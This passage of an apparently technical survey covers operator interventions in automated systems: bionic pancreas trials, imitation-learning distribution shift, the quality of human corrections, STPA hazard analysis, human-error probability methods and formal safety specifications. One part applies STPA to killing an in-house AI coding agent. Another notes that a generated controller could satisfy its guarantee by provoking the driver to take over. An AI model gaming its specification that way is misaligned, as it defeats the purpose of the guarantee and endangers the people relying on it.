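A system can also work without letting users adjust its corrections. In Russell, Beck and colleagues' *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), users announced meals, but the device set every dose. Over 13 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among the 219 people using the device and stayed at 7.7% among the 107 on standard care. Time spent below 54 mg/dL did not differ significantly between the groups. Severe low-glucose events were more frequent with the device, at 17.7 per 100 person-years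 against 10.8, but that difference could easily be chance. Because the comparison group used various kinds of treatment, the trial can't isolate the effect of removing user corrections.

None of the three trials was designed to measure how often users correct a high reading that the algorithm is already treating. The arithmetic shows how such a correction can be dangerous, but to find out how often it causes harm, a trial would have to log each manual dose and how much earlier insulin had not yet taken effect. It would also help users if the pump displayed the amount of insulin yet to take effect before they confirmed a dose, ideally as a forecast of their glucose.

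## What learned components add to the problem

The autopilot at Nagoya followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could work out how it would respond to any input. Many newer machines run a policy, a program that has learned from examples which action to take in each situation. Nobody wrote down how a policy should respond to every operator input, so designers have to test it to find out how it does. A company may also train the next version of its policy on what operators did, and that version can then learn to repeat an operator's mistake.

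### Returning control in an unfamiliar state

In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. Good drivers mostly stay near the centre of their lane, so their recordings rarely show a car at an angle with one wheel on the kerb. A policy controlling a car in that position has few examples to draw on and may choose badly. This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the situations a machine meets.

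The classic analysis, presented at a conference in 2011, is by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a policy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert also met. If mistakes had no after-effects, a run of T steps would contain T × ε of them on average. But a mistake can take the machine somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes, and the limit is then much higher:

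expected mistakes ≤ T² × ε

With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, a run would average 0.1 mistakes if no mistake affected later steps. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the average is about 4.9. The formula gives an upper bound of 10.

The remedy, DAgger, lets the policy act while an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The policy then trains on those situations too. Mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps.

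Later theoretical results are less encouraging for machines that learn only from demonstrations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the machine is naturally stable. For stable machines, the result applies to simple policies, and some common techniques, such as committing to several actions at a time, avoid this error growth.

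An operator can suddenly put a system in a situation that its training did not cover, whereas a learned policy's own mistakes lead there gradually. For example, a remote driver who frees a robotaxi from an alley may leave it at an angle that was absent from its training data. The remote driver may have driven well, and the hazard appears only when the software resumes control.

Robot experiments give some idea of the size of the effect. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an AI agent, not a person, moves a robot arm into position and hands control to a learned policy. The policy completed 83.7% of its subtasks when it started from new positions close to its training data. The system succeeded 72.0% of the time when the agent left the whole task to the policy or handed over far from the training data. The two figures aren't directly comparable,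 because the first is for subtasks and the second is for whole tasks.

*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy for a simulated arm that moves books, mugs and bottles. The policy succeeded in 43.9% of runs from normal starting positions. When restarted in the middle of its own earlier failures, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs at the three easier difficulty levels and 7.6% at the two harder ones. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because it used only situations where the policy had already failed. Designers most need to know how a policy performs after a person hands back control in an awkward position, and neither study measured this.

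A machine can check for unfamiliar states before it accepts control. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) examined a distance measure that flags states far from the training data. The system in *AutoIntervene* (2026) returns control to the policy once the robot's state and the policy's next action resemble the demonstrations again. In *I3L* (2026), the robot discards the plans it made before the takeover and holds its position until it has a new plan. Holding position works for an arm on a bench, but a car in traffic may have nowhere safe to wait.

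### How good operators' corrections are

Developers often record takeovers and use them as training data. If the Mountain View motorcyclist had arrived a few seconds later, the test driver's swerve would have ended without a collision, and the recording would have looked like a successful correction. A policy that copied it could learn to swerve right whenever a car merges from the left, and every car running that policy would do the same.

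*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of real corrections. Eight people with experience of controlling robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing or stuck. The researchers scored each takeover against a separately trained reference policy. In 83.0% of takeovers the arm made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% it moved further from its goal. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

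Some of those corrections may have been scored too low. If a person grasps an object from the left and the reference policy always grasps from the right, a good plan could get a lower score. Even so, the results make it hard to justify treating every correction as an example to imitate.

Late corrections have a different weakness, which Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) explain in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. A robot whose supervisor steps in just before it hits a tree learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. In the paper's tests on a simulated humanoid, runs ended prematurely about three times as often after training on late corrections from an automated expert as after training on the same amount of early ones.

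A policy can learn bad habits even from successful corrections. Li and colleagues had one operator rescue the simulated arm from its failures, kept only the rescues that worked, and trained the policy further on 2,320 of them. The table compares this training with other training. Recovery rates cover the three easier difficulty levels, and results from normal starts cover all five.

| Further training | Recovery from failures | Success from normal starts |
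|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Rescues only | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal mix of both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Training the policy on an operator's rescues more than doubled its recovery rate but cut its success from normal starts by about two thirds. Part of the reason is that the policy copied the operator's slower commands and often ran out of time, so forgotten skills don't fully explain the drop. Moving slowly is sensible when rescuing a dropped mug, but the policy also slowed down during routine work. The study used one operator and one training run per method, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

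### What developers do about poor corrections

Some developers give every human correction a positive training signal, whatever its estimated value, as *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes for humanoid robots in shops. This may work with very skilled operators, but it would reinforce many bad moves if the corrections were like those that Teegavarapu and colleagues measured.

Others filter the data. *DRARL* (2025), which uses road-test records from Beijing and Guangzhou, aims to screen out casual takeovers and those unrelated to the driving policy. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) removes driving after a takeover if the car has almost stopped, which keeps some overcautious behaviour out of the training data. *AutoIntervene* hands control back automatically, partly because operators who decide when to do so may keep control too long and fill the recording with driving the policy could already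 do.

Developers can also edit a correction. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) makes extra copies of drivers' takeovers in which the correction starts earlier, in half-second steps, and adds alternative paths for takeovers that were unnecessary. Moving a correction earlier is a reasonable fix for slow reactions, but it assumes that the same manoeuvre would have been safe earlier.

Zhu and colleagues instead ask the expert to grade, on a four-point scale, how late each intervention was. Their method uses the grades to work out which earlier actions probably led to the takeover. In tests with human experts on a simulated motorway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs with their method, compared with 85% with a policy that simply imitated the corrections. The difference was smaller at a roundabout (24% compared with 36%) and at a junction (40% compared with 45%).

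An older method in the same motorway test treated uncorrected driving as good driving, and its policy failed in every run. An operator who does nothing may approve of what the machine is doing, but may also be distracted or waiting to see whether it recovers.

Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as hints. Their robot gets a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, and the bonus loses influence as takeovers become rarer, so success at the task matters most in the end. The bonus must apply only to the correction, because if it also rewards the moves just before the takeover, the robot learns to value the mistakes that made someone step in.

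On a real two-armed robot, this method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while the same method without the bonus never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans, it succeeded in 70% of trials with the bonus and 30% without it, though each version had only ten trials. In simulations, plain imitation did about as well as the new method when corrections were perfect, and the new method had its largest advantage when corrections were worst.

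The lucky swerve could still get past most of these safeguards, because it was prompt, brief and apparently successful. To catch it, a developer would have to replay the scene with other traffic in the right-hand lane.

### When assistance adapts to a distorted signal

Some systems adjust their help to the operator's measured state, such as workload. For example, a steering assistant might ease off when the driver's effort rises above a normal range. If a fault makes it pull gently to the left, the driver steers right to compensate. But if the assistant recalculates the normal range from recent driving, it soon counts the extra effort as normal and keeps pulling, so the driver's sensible correction helps to hide the fault.

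Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, analyse this loop in aircraft where the automation's command is added to the pilot's. Faulty assistance changes the flight path, which changes the pilot's inputs and so the measured workload. If the system derives its workload limits from the actual flight, the limits shift with the fault and continue to allow it. In simulation, the researchers' own earlier method failed in this way when the assistance drifted steadily.

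Their solution is to run a second simulation alongside the flight, in which a model pilot flies the same task without assistance. The system takes its workload limits from this unassisted flight, which a fault in the assistance can't affect. It also uses barrier functions, which a later section explains, to limit how far the assistance may move the real aircraft from the simulated one. Switching the assistance off always satisfies the limits.

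The test used a simulated F-16 following a changing target pitch angle. The assistance started after ten seconds, either working properly or with one of four faults. The table shows the change in average tracking error compared with the model pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without the new limits | With the new limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
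| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The limits removed most of the harm from every fault, but also more than half the benefit of assistance that was working properly. Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on how often the assistance fails and how much damage each failure does.

The study used a short formula, not people, to represent a well-trained pilot, and measured workload by how large and fast the formula's commands were. A real pilot might be tired or fly differently from the formula. A gust could also push the real aircraft away from the simulated one, and the system might then restrict assistance that was working correctly.

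The method doesn't protect against operator error, because it changes only the automation's command and passes the pilot's on unchanged. As a last resort, it leaves the pilot to fly without assistance, which would be the wrong response if the pilot had misread the situation. The simulated assistance did not learn from data, but a system that learned an operator's "normal" workload from recordings of assisted flights could fail in the same way, and its designers would have more trouble noticing.

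### Whether learned systems cope better with odd inputs

Fixed rules also respond badly to inputs that their designers didn't foresee. In the 2012 Moscow landing, a fixed rule kept the thrust reversers shut after a soft touchdown. A learned system that combined height, wheel speed and other evidence might have recognised the landing. Rueß and Burton call this flexibility with imprecise and unforeseen inputs a main attraction of AI, but add that it makes the system's behaviour harder to predict. Neural networks, for example, can respond unpredictably to even small changes in their input. The learned system might respond to an unusual combination of readings by opening the reversers in flight, which the fixed rule was there to prevent.

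After training on rescues, the robot policy in *FailPoint-X* recovered from far more of its failures, and nobody had to write a rule for each one. But the improvement varied so much between tasks that the average gives little idea of how the policy will do on a particular one. When the task was to stand two books upright, the policy recovered from 86% of failures, compared with 13% after further training on the original demonstrations. When the task was to put a bottle in a rack and close a drawer, recovery was 11%, slightly below the 13% achieved with further training on the original demonstrations.

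The reply is probably right about everyday variation, such as hesitant steering or loosely worded instructions, because training data can include plenty of it. It is much weaker for rare inputs, which are the most likely to put the machine in an unfamiliar situation. A fixed rule may also handle rare inputs badly, but a program can search a small set of rules for the bad response before anyone uses the machine, as in the example of the car with three modes. No comparable search covers every image a camera might capture. A cautious designer could therefore use learned software to interpret what an operator wants and a simpler program with fixed limits to check the resulting action.

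## Finding operator hazards before a system is used

Investigators identified most of the dangers described so far after an accident had happened. Designers would rather find them by analyzing the design before the system is used, and many do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues. Older methods mostly cover parts that might break, while STPA also covers commands that could cause harm when every part is working and every person is acting sensibly.

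### The four steps

Take a robotaxi that stops when it is unsure and asks a remote assistant, who can answer "proceed". In the first of the four steps that Leveson and Thomas set out, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. Two hazards are enough for this example:

- H1: The car is too close to people or objects, or to a place where someone may suddenly appear, to stop in time.
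- H2: The car is standing where traffic may hit it.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The assistant sits above the driving software, which sits above the car. The diagram can expose gaps, for instance that the assistant never sees what the car does after an answer.

In the third step, analysts go through every command and identify the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. A command given in those circumstances is called an unsafe control action. In the fourth step, they write causal scenarios, which explain why someone would give an unsafe command or how a safe one could go wrong on its way to the plant.

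Analysts put human commands through the same steps as software commands. Switching off an aircraft's brake control unit is sensible if the unit malfunctions, but Leveson and Thomas list the same action as unsafe when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs their anti-skid function. The entry has to describe the actual state of the brakes. The crew's belief that the unit is faulty belongs in the fourth step, as a possible cause. Analysts therefore record the dangerous action before they consider whether anyone would have a good reason for it, which makes well-meant interventions harder to overlook.

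### One command, four ways to go wrong

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The operator may fail to give it, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. The last way applies only to commands that have a duration, as "proceed" would if it opened a permission that lasted until the assistant withdrew it.

| Type | Unsafe action | Hazard | Why it could look right |
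|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant withholds "proceed" when the car is on a railway crossing and the road ahead is clear | H2 | Waiting seems cautious, and the video doesn't show the rails |
| Provided when harmful | The assistant answers "proceed" when a school bus ahead has active signals | H1 | The lane beside the bus is empty |
| Wrong time | "Proceed" reaches the car after a gap in oncoming traffic has closed | H1 | The gap in the picture was big enough |
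| Wrong order | The assistant answers "proceed" before checking a pedestrian the car has also asked about | H1 | The second question was further down the screen |
| Stopped too soon | The assistant withdraws permission when the car is halfway across a junction | H2 | A cyclist has just come into view |
| Applied too long | The permission stays open after a road worker steps into the lane | H1 | The lane was empty when the assistant last looked |

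A team that regards stopping as always safe would probably miss the railway crossing and the junction.

Analysts turn an entry into a safety constraint by reversing it. The school-bus and traffic-gap entries become:

- The assistant must not answer "proceed" while a school bus ahead has active signals.
- "Proceed" must not take effect more than T seconds after the camera took the picture that the assistant judged.

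The first constraint forbids the kind of answer the agent gave in Austin. But an agent who misreads the scene can violate the constraint without knowing it, so the designers need to constrain the car as well.

Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" for numbers like T until engineers have worked them out. In the earlier left-turn example, T could be at most 2.2 seconds, but the agent took four seconds just to think. Training is unlikely to make up that difference, so asking would be pointless under this constraint.

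### Why a sensible person would do it

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way to carry out the fourth step, partly so that reviewers can check the scenarios for gaps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe the four classes of scenario that it uses. For the school bus, they could include:

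- The feedback is correct, but the action is unsafe. The assistant sees the flashing lights and misunderstands the question.
- The feedback is wrong, late or missing. A passing lorry hides the stop arms.
- The command is safe but doesn't get through properly. The assistant answers "stay", and the message goes to another car.
- The safe command arrives, but the plant doesn't respond as expected. The car has already settled the question for itself and driven off.

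Someone looking only for human error would miss the last case. It is realistic, because Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests for help themselves before an agent replies.

These classes don't explain why a person misunderstands a question. In an MIT thesis, France (2017) observed that STPA gave analysts little guidance on human behaviour, and proposed an extension for human controllers. The analyst asks how the operator chose the action, what they believed about the system, and how they came to believe it.

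*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) describes an accident that shows why the three questions are useful. An airliner sank below its approach path, and the pilot raised the nose to slow the descent. The autothrottle, which can control engine power automatically, did not activate and add power. The crew tried to abandon the landing, but the aircraft hit a sea wall. The details match Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013.

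Raising the nose would have been reasonable if the autothrottle had been controlling the speed, as the pilot believed it would. The autothrottle does activate automatically in many other situations. It probably would have here if both pilots' flight directors, the displays that guide them in steering, had been off, but one was still on. To prevent a repeat, the airline could teach pilots about this exception, the manufacturer could display a clear warning when the autothrottle is inactive, or its engineers could remove the exception.

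*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applied the extension to stall recovery, using scenarios from Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Leveson and Thomas describe how the autopilot shut off when ice blocked a speed sensor, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. Pulling the nose up is much less dangerous with that protection, so a pilot who had missed the mode change could easily have thought it was safe.

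France also compared four versions of an automated parking assistant, each with a different level of automation. Designers can use such a comparison to choose between versions before building any.

### Applying the method to AI systems

Carlucci and colleagues analysed an AI coding agent used inside the company that developed it. The company's engineers can "kill" a running copy of the model. The analysis lists failing to kill an unresponsive model as unsafe, but it also lists killing a model that is operating normally.

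The entry is a good example of a stop that only looks safe, but Carlucci and colleagues link it to two hazards that stopping a working model doesn't obviously cause: safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, and tasks beyond those the company has validated. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider adding a hazard when an unsafe action fits none on the list, which would have helped here.

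The paper's causal scenarios give better reasons. The engineer may interrupt a job after the model has deleted the old data but before it has written the new data. The interruption may also leave shared files locked. These scenarios suggest narrowing the entry to killing the model partway through a change that it can't safely leave unfinished. The company could then add a gentler stop that completes or reverses the current change, and keep the immediate stop for a model that is doing damage.

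Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about AI companies in general. They used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, and a second copy of the model grouped these into 35 types. They warn that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They have not confirmed that any of the scenarios occurs in practice.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a sepsis warning for premature babies, a learning system for insulin dosing, and image generators for storyboards. It found that STPA's main concepts carried over, with some adaptation for opaque models and complex outputs. The paper describes the insulin system as having no human in the loop, but anyone who can inject extra insulin with a separate pen is a controller, even if the designers didn't intend it, and belongs in the control diagram.

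*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. It concentrates on a simple control loop and leaves to later work the controllers that combine a person and an AI, so it omits much of what makes blended control difficult.

Other practical guidance is also patchy. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.8 Human/machine interactions* tells developers to identify how interactions between people and a machine could cause deviations, but its "Practical guidance" section contains only "To be determined". The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* is more concrete. In its analysis of a remotely operated machine, sending a "Request Control" message unintentionally is hazardous because the machine may leave the fleet system's control without the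 remote operator knowing, while losing such a message doesn't directly create a hazard. The crew of the USS John S. McCain had a similar problem when steering control moved to another station without their noticing.

### Putting a probability on human error

Unlike STPA, some methods estimate how often an operator will make a mistake. Two of the best known came out of work on nuclear power and other high-risk industries.

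In THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, analysts divide a task into steps such as reading a gauge or turning a valve. They look up an error probability for each step, adjust it for conditions such as stress, and combine the results.

THERP also accounts for one error making another more likely. Suppose that each of two remote agents wrongly says "No" about 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. THERP's formula for high dependence is a better model of two people looking at the same unclear video. Under it, once the first agent is wrong, the second is wrong with probability (1 + 0.05)/2, or 52.5%. Both are therefore wrong in about 2.6% of cases, about ten times as often as if their errors were independent.

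HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. The analyst picks a general type of task, which has a standard error probability, and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely. For a routine, rapid task the standard figure is 2%. Shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11, and a signal that is hard to pick out by up to 10. The analyst decides how much of each maximum applies. With 20% of the first and 10% of the second,

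error probability = 0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1] × [(10 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] ≈ 0.11

A second analyst might choose 40% and 30%, which gives 0.37. Both choices are defensible, and the results differ by a factor of more than three.

Leveson and Thomas object that such methods treat human errors as random events, which they aren't. This objection is good for rare situations, where the circumstances largely determine what people do, but weaker for tasks that people repeat often. Hans and Adamy, for example, could measure how often Vay's trainees braked late.

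A more serious problem is that the analyst has to know which action counts as the error. The test driver at Mountain View was there to take over when he sensed danger, and he did. An analyst using THERP could include "fails to check the next lane", but only after someone had realised that a takeover could be harmful. Some later methods in this family look for situations that lead skilled operators into harmful actions.

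The two approaches are therefore most useful together. Analysts can use STPA to identify a wrong "proceed" as an unsafe action, then estimate its probability to decide whether one answer should be enough to move the car. STPA does not provide that estimate because it is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists, and rank the actions by the losses they could cause.

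### What comparisons have found

According to Leveson and Thomas, many evaluations have compared STPA with four traditional methods, including fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis. In every one, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Some of the systems had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause.

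These results are striking, but they come from the method's developers, who refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. Finding more scenarios also doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. In a 2019 case study, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure modes and effects analysis to the same collision-avoidance system and got similar results from both. None of these comparisons included THERP or HEART, so they can't show which approach would catch more well-meant interventions.

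### What an analysis can miss

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that engineers can't list every unsafe action, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a street scene produce more than a million combinations, and any of them could affect whether "proceed" is safe.

Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe action are "provably complete". That may be true, but a complete list of types doesn't guarantee that analysts will think of every circumstance. They reply more convincingly that analysts work backwards from hazards and don't need to examine each combination. For example, one of the twenty facts is "a school bus ahead has active signals", and a single entry covers the half a million combinations in which it is true.

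This works only for facts and actions that someone thinks of. Harel describes a 2001 incident near Kandahar in which someone replaced the battery of a GPS unit that held the coordinates of an air strike's target. The unit restarted with its own position in place of the target's. Few analysts would have listed this well-meant battery change as a command, but once it is listed, it is easy to see when it would be dangerous.

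Harel proposes that designers define a limited set of operating scenarios, and that the running system check whether all its parts are in the same one. Such a check might have helped at Nagoya, where the crew were trying to land while the autopilot was set to climb away. But the system has to recognise what the crew are trying to do, and designers may overlook a scenario just as they may overlook an unsafe action. When the system cannot determine the scenario, Harel would have it switch to a safe mode, but a car in a live traffic lane may have no safe mode.

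The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, but they say STPA lets reviewers inspect these judgements. That is an advantage over a single HEART figure, though reviewers can inspect only what the analysts wrote down. Harrington warns in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) that analysts without much training in human factors may miss important interactions. The paper sets out a process to help them and demonstrates it on home medical tests.

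A company could estimate how many unsafe actions it has missed by having two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 40 unsafe actions and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 40, so its 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together the teams have found 50, leaving about ten still to find. The true number missed is probably higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The second team should therefore include people who have operated such a system.

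## Putting the operator into a safety specification

A hazard analysis gives designers a list of dangerous commands. To prove that a system handles these commands safely, they also need a safety specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do and what the designers assume. Assumptions about the operator are the hardest to get right.

### The basic requirement

Let S be the safety envelope. The basic requirement is that from every state in S, the next state is also in S. A system that starts in S then stays in S for as long as it runs. The emergency braking formula given earlier, EB(S) ⊆ S, has this form.

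With an operator, the next state also depends on the operator's input, h. Let H be the set of inputs that the designers assume the operator might give. The requirement becomes:

for every state s in S and every input h in H, next(s, h) is in S

Here "next" includes the machine's own response. The requirement doesn't cover inputs outside H. A larger H therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but it is harder to achieve, and S usually has to shrink.

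### Three choices of H

The simplest choice is to assume that nobody touches the controls, so H contains only "no input". This gives the easiest proof and the largest envelope, but the proof stops applying as soon as an operator intervenes.

Designers can instead limit H to what the procedures allow. This keeps the envelope fairly large, but the guarantee then depends on training, clear manuals and operators who agree that the procedure fits the situation. TCAS advisories, for example, work only if both crews follow them, and at Überlingen one crew didn't. Designers can sometimes compute suitable procedures. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) gives a method for finding the least restrictive rules under which a system can guarantee safety, but leaves open how to present them to operators.

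The most cautious choice is to put every physically possible input in H. No operator, however careless or mistaken, can then give an input outside H. But the machine must always be able to handle the worst thing the operator could do, which can make it very conservative in ordinary use.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) lets H vary with the situation. A designer might, for example, exclude actions that the operator would know to be harmful. This suits well-meant interventions, because H still contains the mistakes of someone who doesn't see the danger. The Mountain View test driver hadn't seen the motorcycle, so his swerve would have stayed in H. But the machine has to estimate what the operator knows. If it had wrongly estimated that he had seen the motorcycle, it would have excluded the swerve from H and been unprepared for it.

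### How much room a braking car needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s². The distance it needs to stop depends on what the driver might do.

| What the driver may do (H) | Calculation | Distance needed | Time to impact when braking starts or the driver intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25 m | 1.25 s |
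| Delay the braking by up to a second, as procedure allows | 20 + 25 | 45 m | 2.25 s |
| Anything for up to a second, at worst accelerating at 3 m/s² | 21.5 + 23² / (2 × 8) | 54.6 m | 2.7 s |

The proof for the 25-metre specification starts from the car's stopping distance, which is v²/16 metres at speed v. S therefore contains every state in which the obstacle is at least that far away. If the car brakes for t seconds, it covers vt − 4t² metres, and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount. So a car that starts braking with just enough room still has just enough room at every moment until it stops.

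The proof is correct, but the specification still permits a crash. Suppose the car starts to brake 25 metres from an obstacle, and the driver, who has a lorry close behind, thinks the car is reacting to a false alarm. The driver presses the accelerator to cancel the braking and realises the mistake a second later. By then the car is 3.5 metres away and going at 23 m/s. Even with full braking it hits the obstacle at 21.7 m/s, faster than it was going when it first braked. The specification allows this because pressing the accelerator isn't in H.

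If the driver did the same thing at 45 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at 12.4 m/s. At 54.6 metres it would just stop in time.

The 54.6-metre calculation is a special case of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a safe following distance as one that prevents a crash even if the rear car accelerates during its response time before braking:

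distance = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve afterwards, and c is the front car's hardest braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rear car may do anything physically possible during the response time. The formula applies equally to a driver who may do anything for that long.

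If the car in front is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 29.6 metres, a gap of about 1.5 seconds, which many drivers would accept. The strict specification is most annoying near stationary objects, such as the end of a queue. At this speed, a driver who can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to move two metres to the side. A car that brakes at 54.6 metres therefore brakes nearly two seconds before the driver's last chance to steer around the obstacle.

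Drivers may respond by switching the system off, which is the concern about false braking in UN Regulation 131. Suppose the 25-metre version would prevent 80% of crashes and the 54.6-metre version all of them. If everyone left the first version on but more than a fifth of drivers switched off the second, the stricter specification would prevent fewer crashes. How many drivers would switch it off is an open question.

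The strict specification also assumes that the driver's input ends after one second. If the driver could hold the accelerator down indefinitely, no distance would be long enough. The car would have to start ignoring the pedal at some point, which conflicts with the driver's right under Regulation 152 to take control at any time.

### Guarantees with conditions

Each of these specifications has the form "if the operator's inputs stay in H, the car stays in S". Assume-guarantee reasoning combines such statements, so that each part of a system can rely on what other parts guarantee. For example, the developers of the braking software may assume that the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s², and the team that builds the brakes has to guarantee it, but no team can guarantee that the driver's inputs will stay in H.

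*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes one problem with such conditional guarantees: the system may do anything once the assumption fails. Its example is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system could serve none of them and still meet its specification.

The other problem is that a system can meet its specification by making the assumption fail. Suppose a car must stay in its lane as long as the driver doesn't take over. It could satisfy this requirement by swerving so alarmingly that the driver grabs the wheel. An engineer wouldn't design that, but a program that generates controllers automatically might produce such a controller if nothing in the specification forbids it.

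Bloem and colleagues want systems to keep meeting their guarantees as well as possible after an assumption fails, and to help others keep to the assumptions. They find that every approach they review falls short in some way. One approach tolerates a limited number of violations if the system has enough time to recover between them. An emergency braking system could similarly have a second guarantee for when the driver presses the accelerator, such as full braking as soon as the driver releases it. This wouldn't always prevent the crash, but it would reduce the damage.

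### What perception must get right

Rueß and Burton use the same reasoning to work out how good a car's perception needs to be. They start from the result they want, which is that the car stays in S, and work backwards through the controller. The controller's weakest precondition, wp(controller)(S), is the set of all context models to which the controller responds safely. Perception then has to meet this requirement:

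for every x in S, perception(x) is in wp(controller)(S)

In other words, whenever the real situation is safe, perception must give the controller a context model that leads to a safe response.

Suppose the controller starts braking when the context model estimates that the obstacle is 50 metres away. With no driver input, a car at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop, so perception can overestimate the distance by up to 25 metres. If the driver may delay braking by a second, the permitted error falls to 5 metres. If the driver may also accelerate, even perfect perception isn't enough, because the car needs 54.6 metres. An engineer who chooses a camera without knowing H could choose one that is far too inaccurate.

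x refers to the real world, but perception produces only a description of it. A context model that puts an obstacle 60 metres away is harmless if the true distance is 58 metres but very dangerous if it is 20. The requirement must therefore link the description to the world, for example through the maximum error in metres used here.

The perception requirement remains valid after a controller update if the new controller responds safely to every context model that the old one did. Rueß and Burton's printed formula for this reverses the two sets of context models, probably by mistake. They present the whole method as an initial idea that still needs testing on real systems.

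Designers should limit the errors of remote agents whose answers enter the context model, just as they limit the camera's errors.

### Calling a person early enough

Sometimes no automatic controller can meet the specification, because other road users could always make it fail. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that generates a controller for such cases. The controller has to call a person early enough for them to respond, but only when necessary.

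In the main example, car A must follow car B along a road divided into squares without losing sight of B. A third car, C, can cut in and block A's view and path, so A can't guarantee success on its own.

The program treats this as a game between the controller and its surroundings:

1. It finds the moves by which the surroundings could force a failure and draws them as a graph.
2. It removes the states that are too close to failure for the driver to respond in time. The designer sets the response time, T, as a number of steps.
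3. In what remains, it finds the cheapest set of moves that cuts every route to failure. An early call can cost more, because the driver would be in control for longer.
4. The controller watches for those moves and calls the driver if one of them happens.

With T set to one step, the program found three combinations of moves by B and C that should trigger a call.

The generated controller guarantees correct operation until it calls the driver and for the next T − 1 steps. After that, the guarantee depends on the driver having taken over, and it doesn't cover what the driver does. The driver may also take control at any time without a call, as the test driver did at Mountain View, and the guarantee doesn't cover that either. Li and colleagues chose not to let the controller override the driver because they considered overrides unsafe, since it is hard to model the surroundings fully.

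The paper cites driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, which would make T too short for the slower drivers in the takeover experiments described earlier. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015) instead includes operators' imperfections in the model, using a remotely controlled drone as its example.

### Learning a model of the operator

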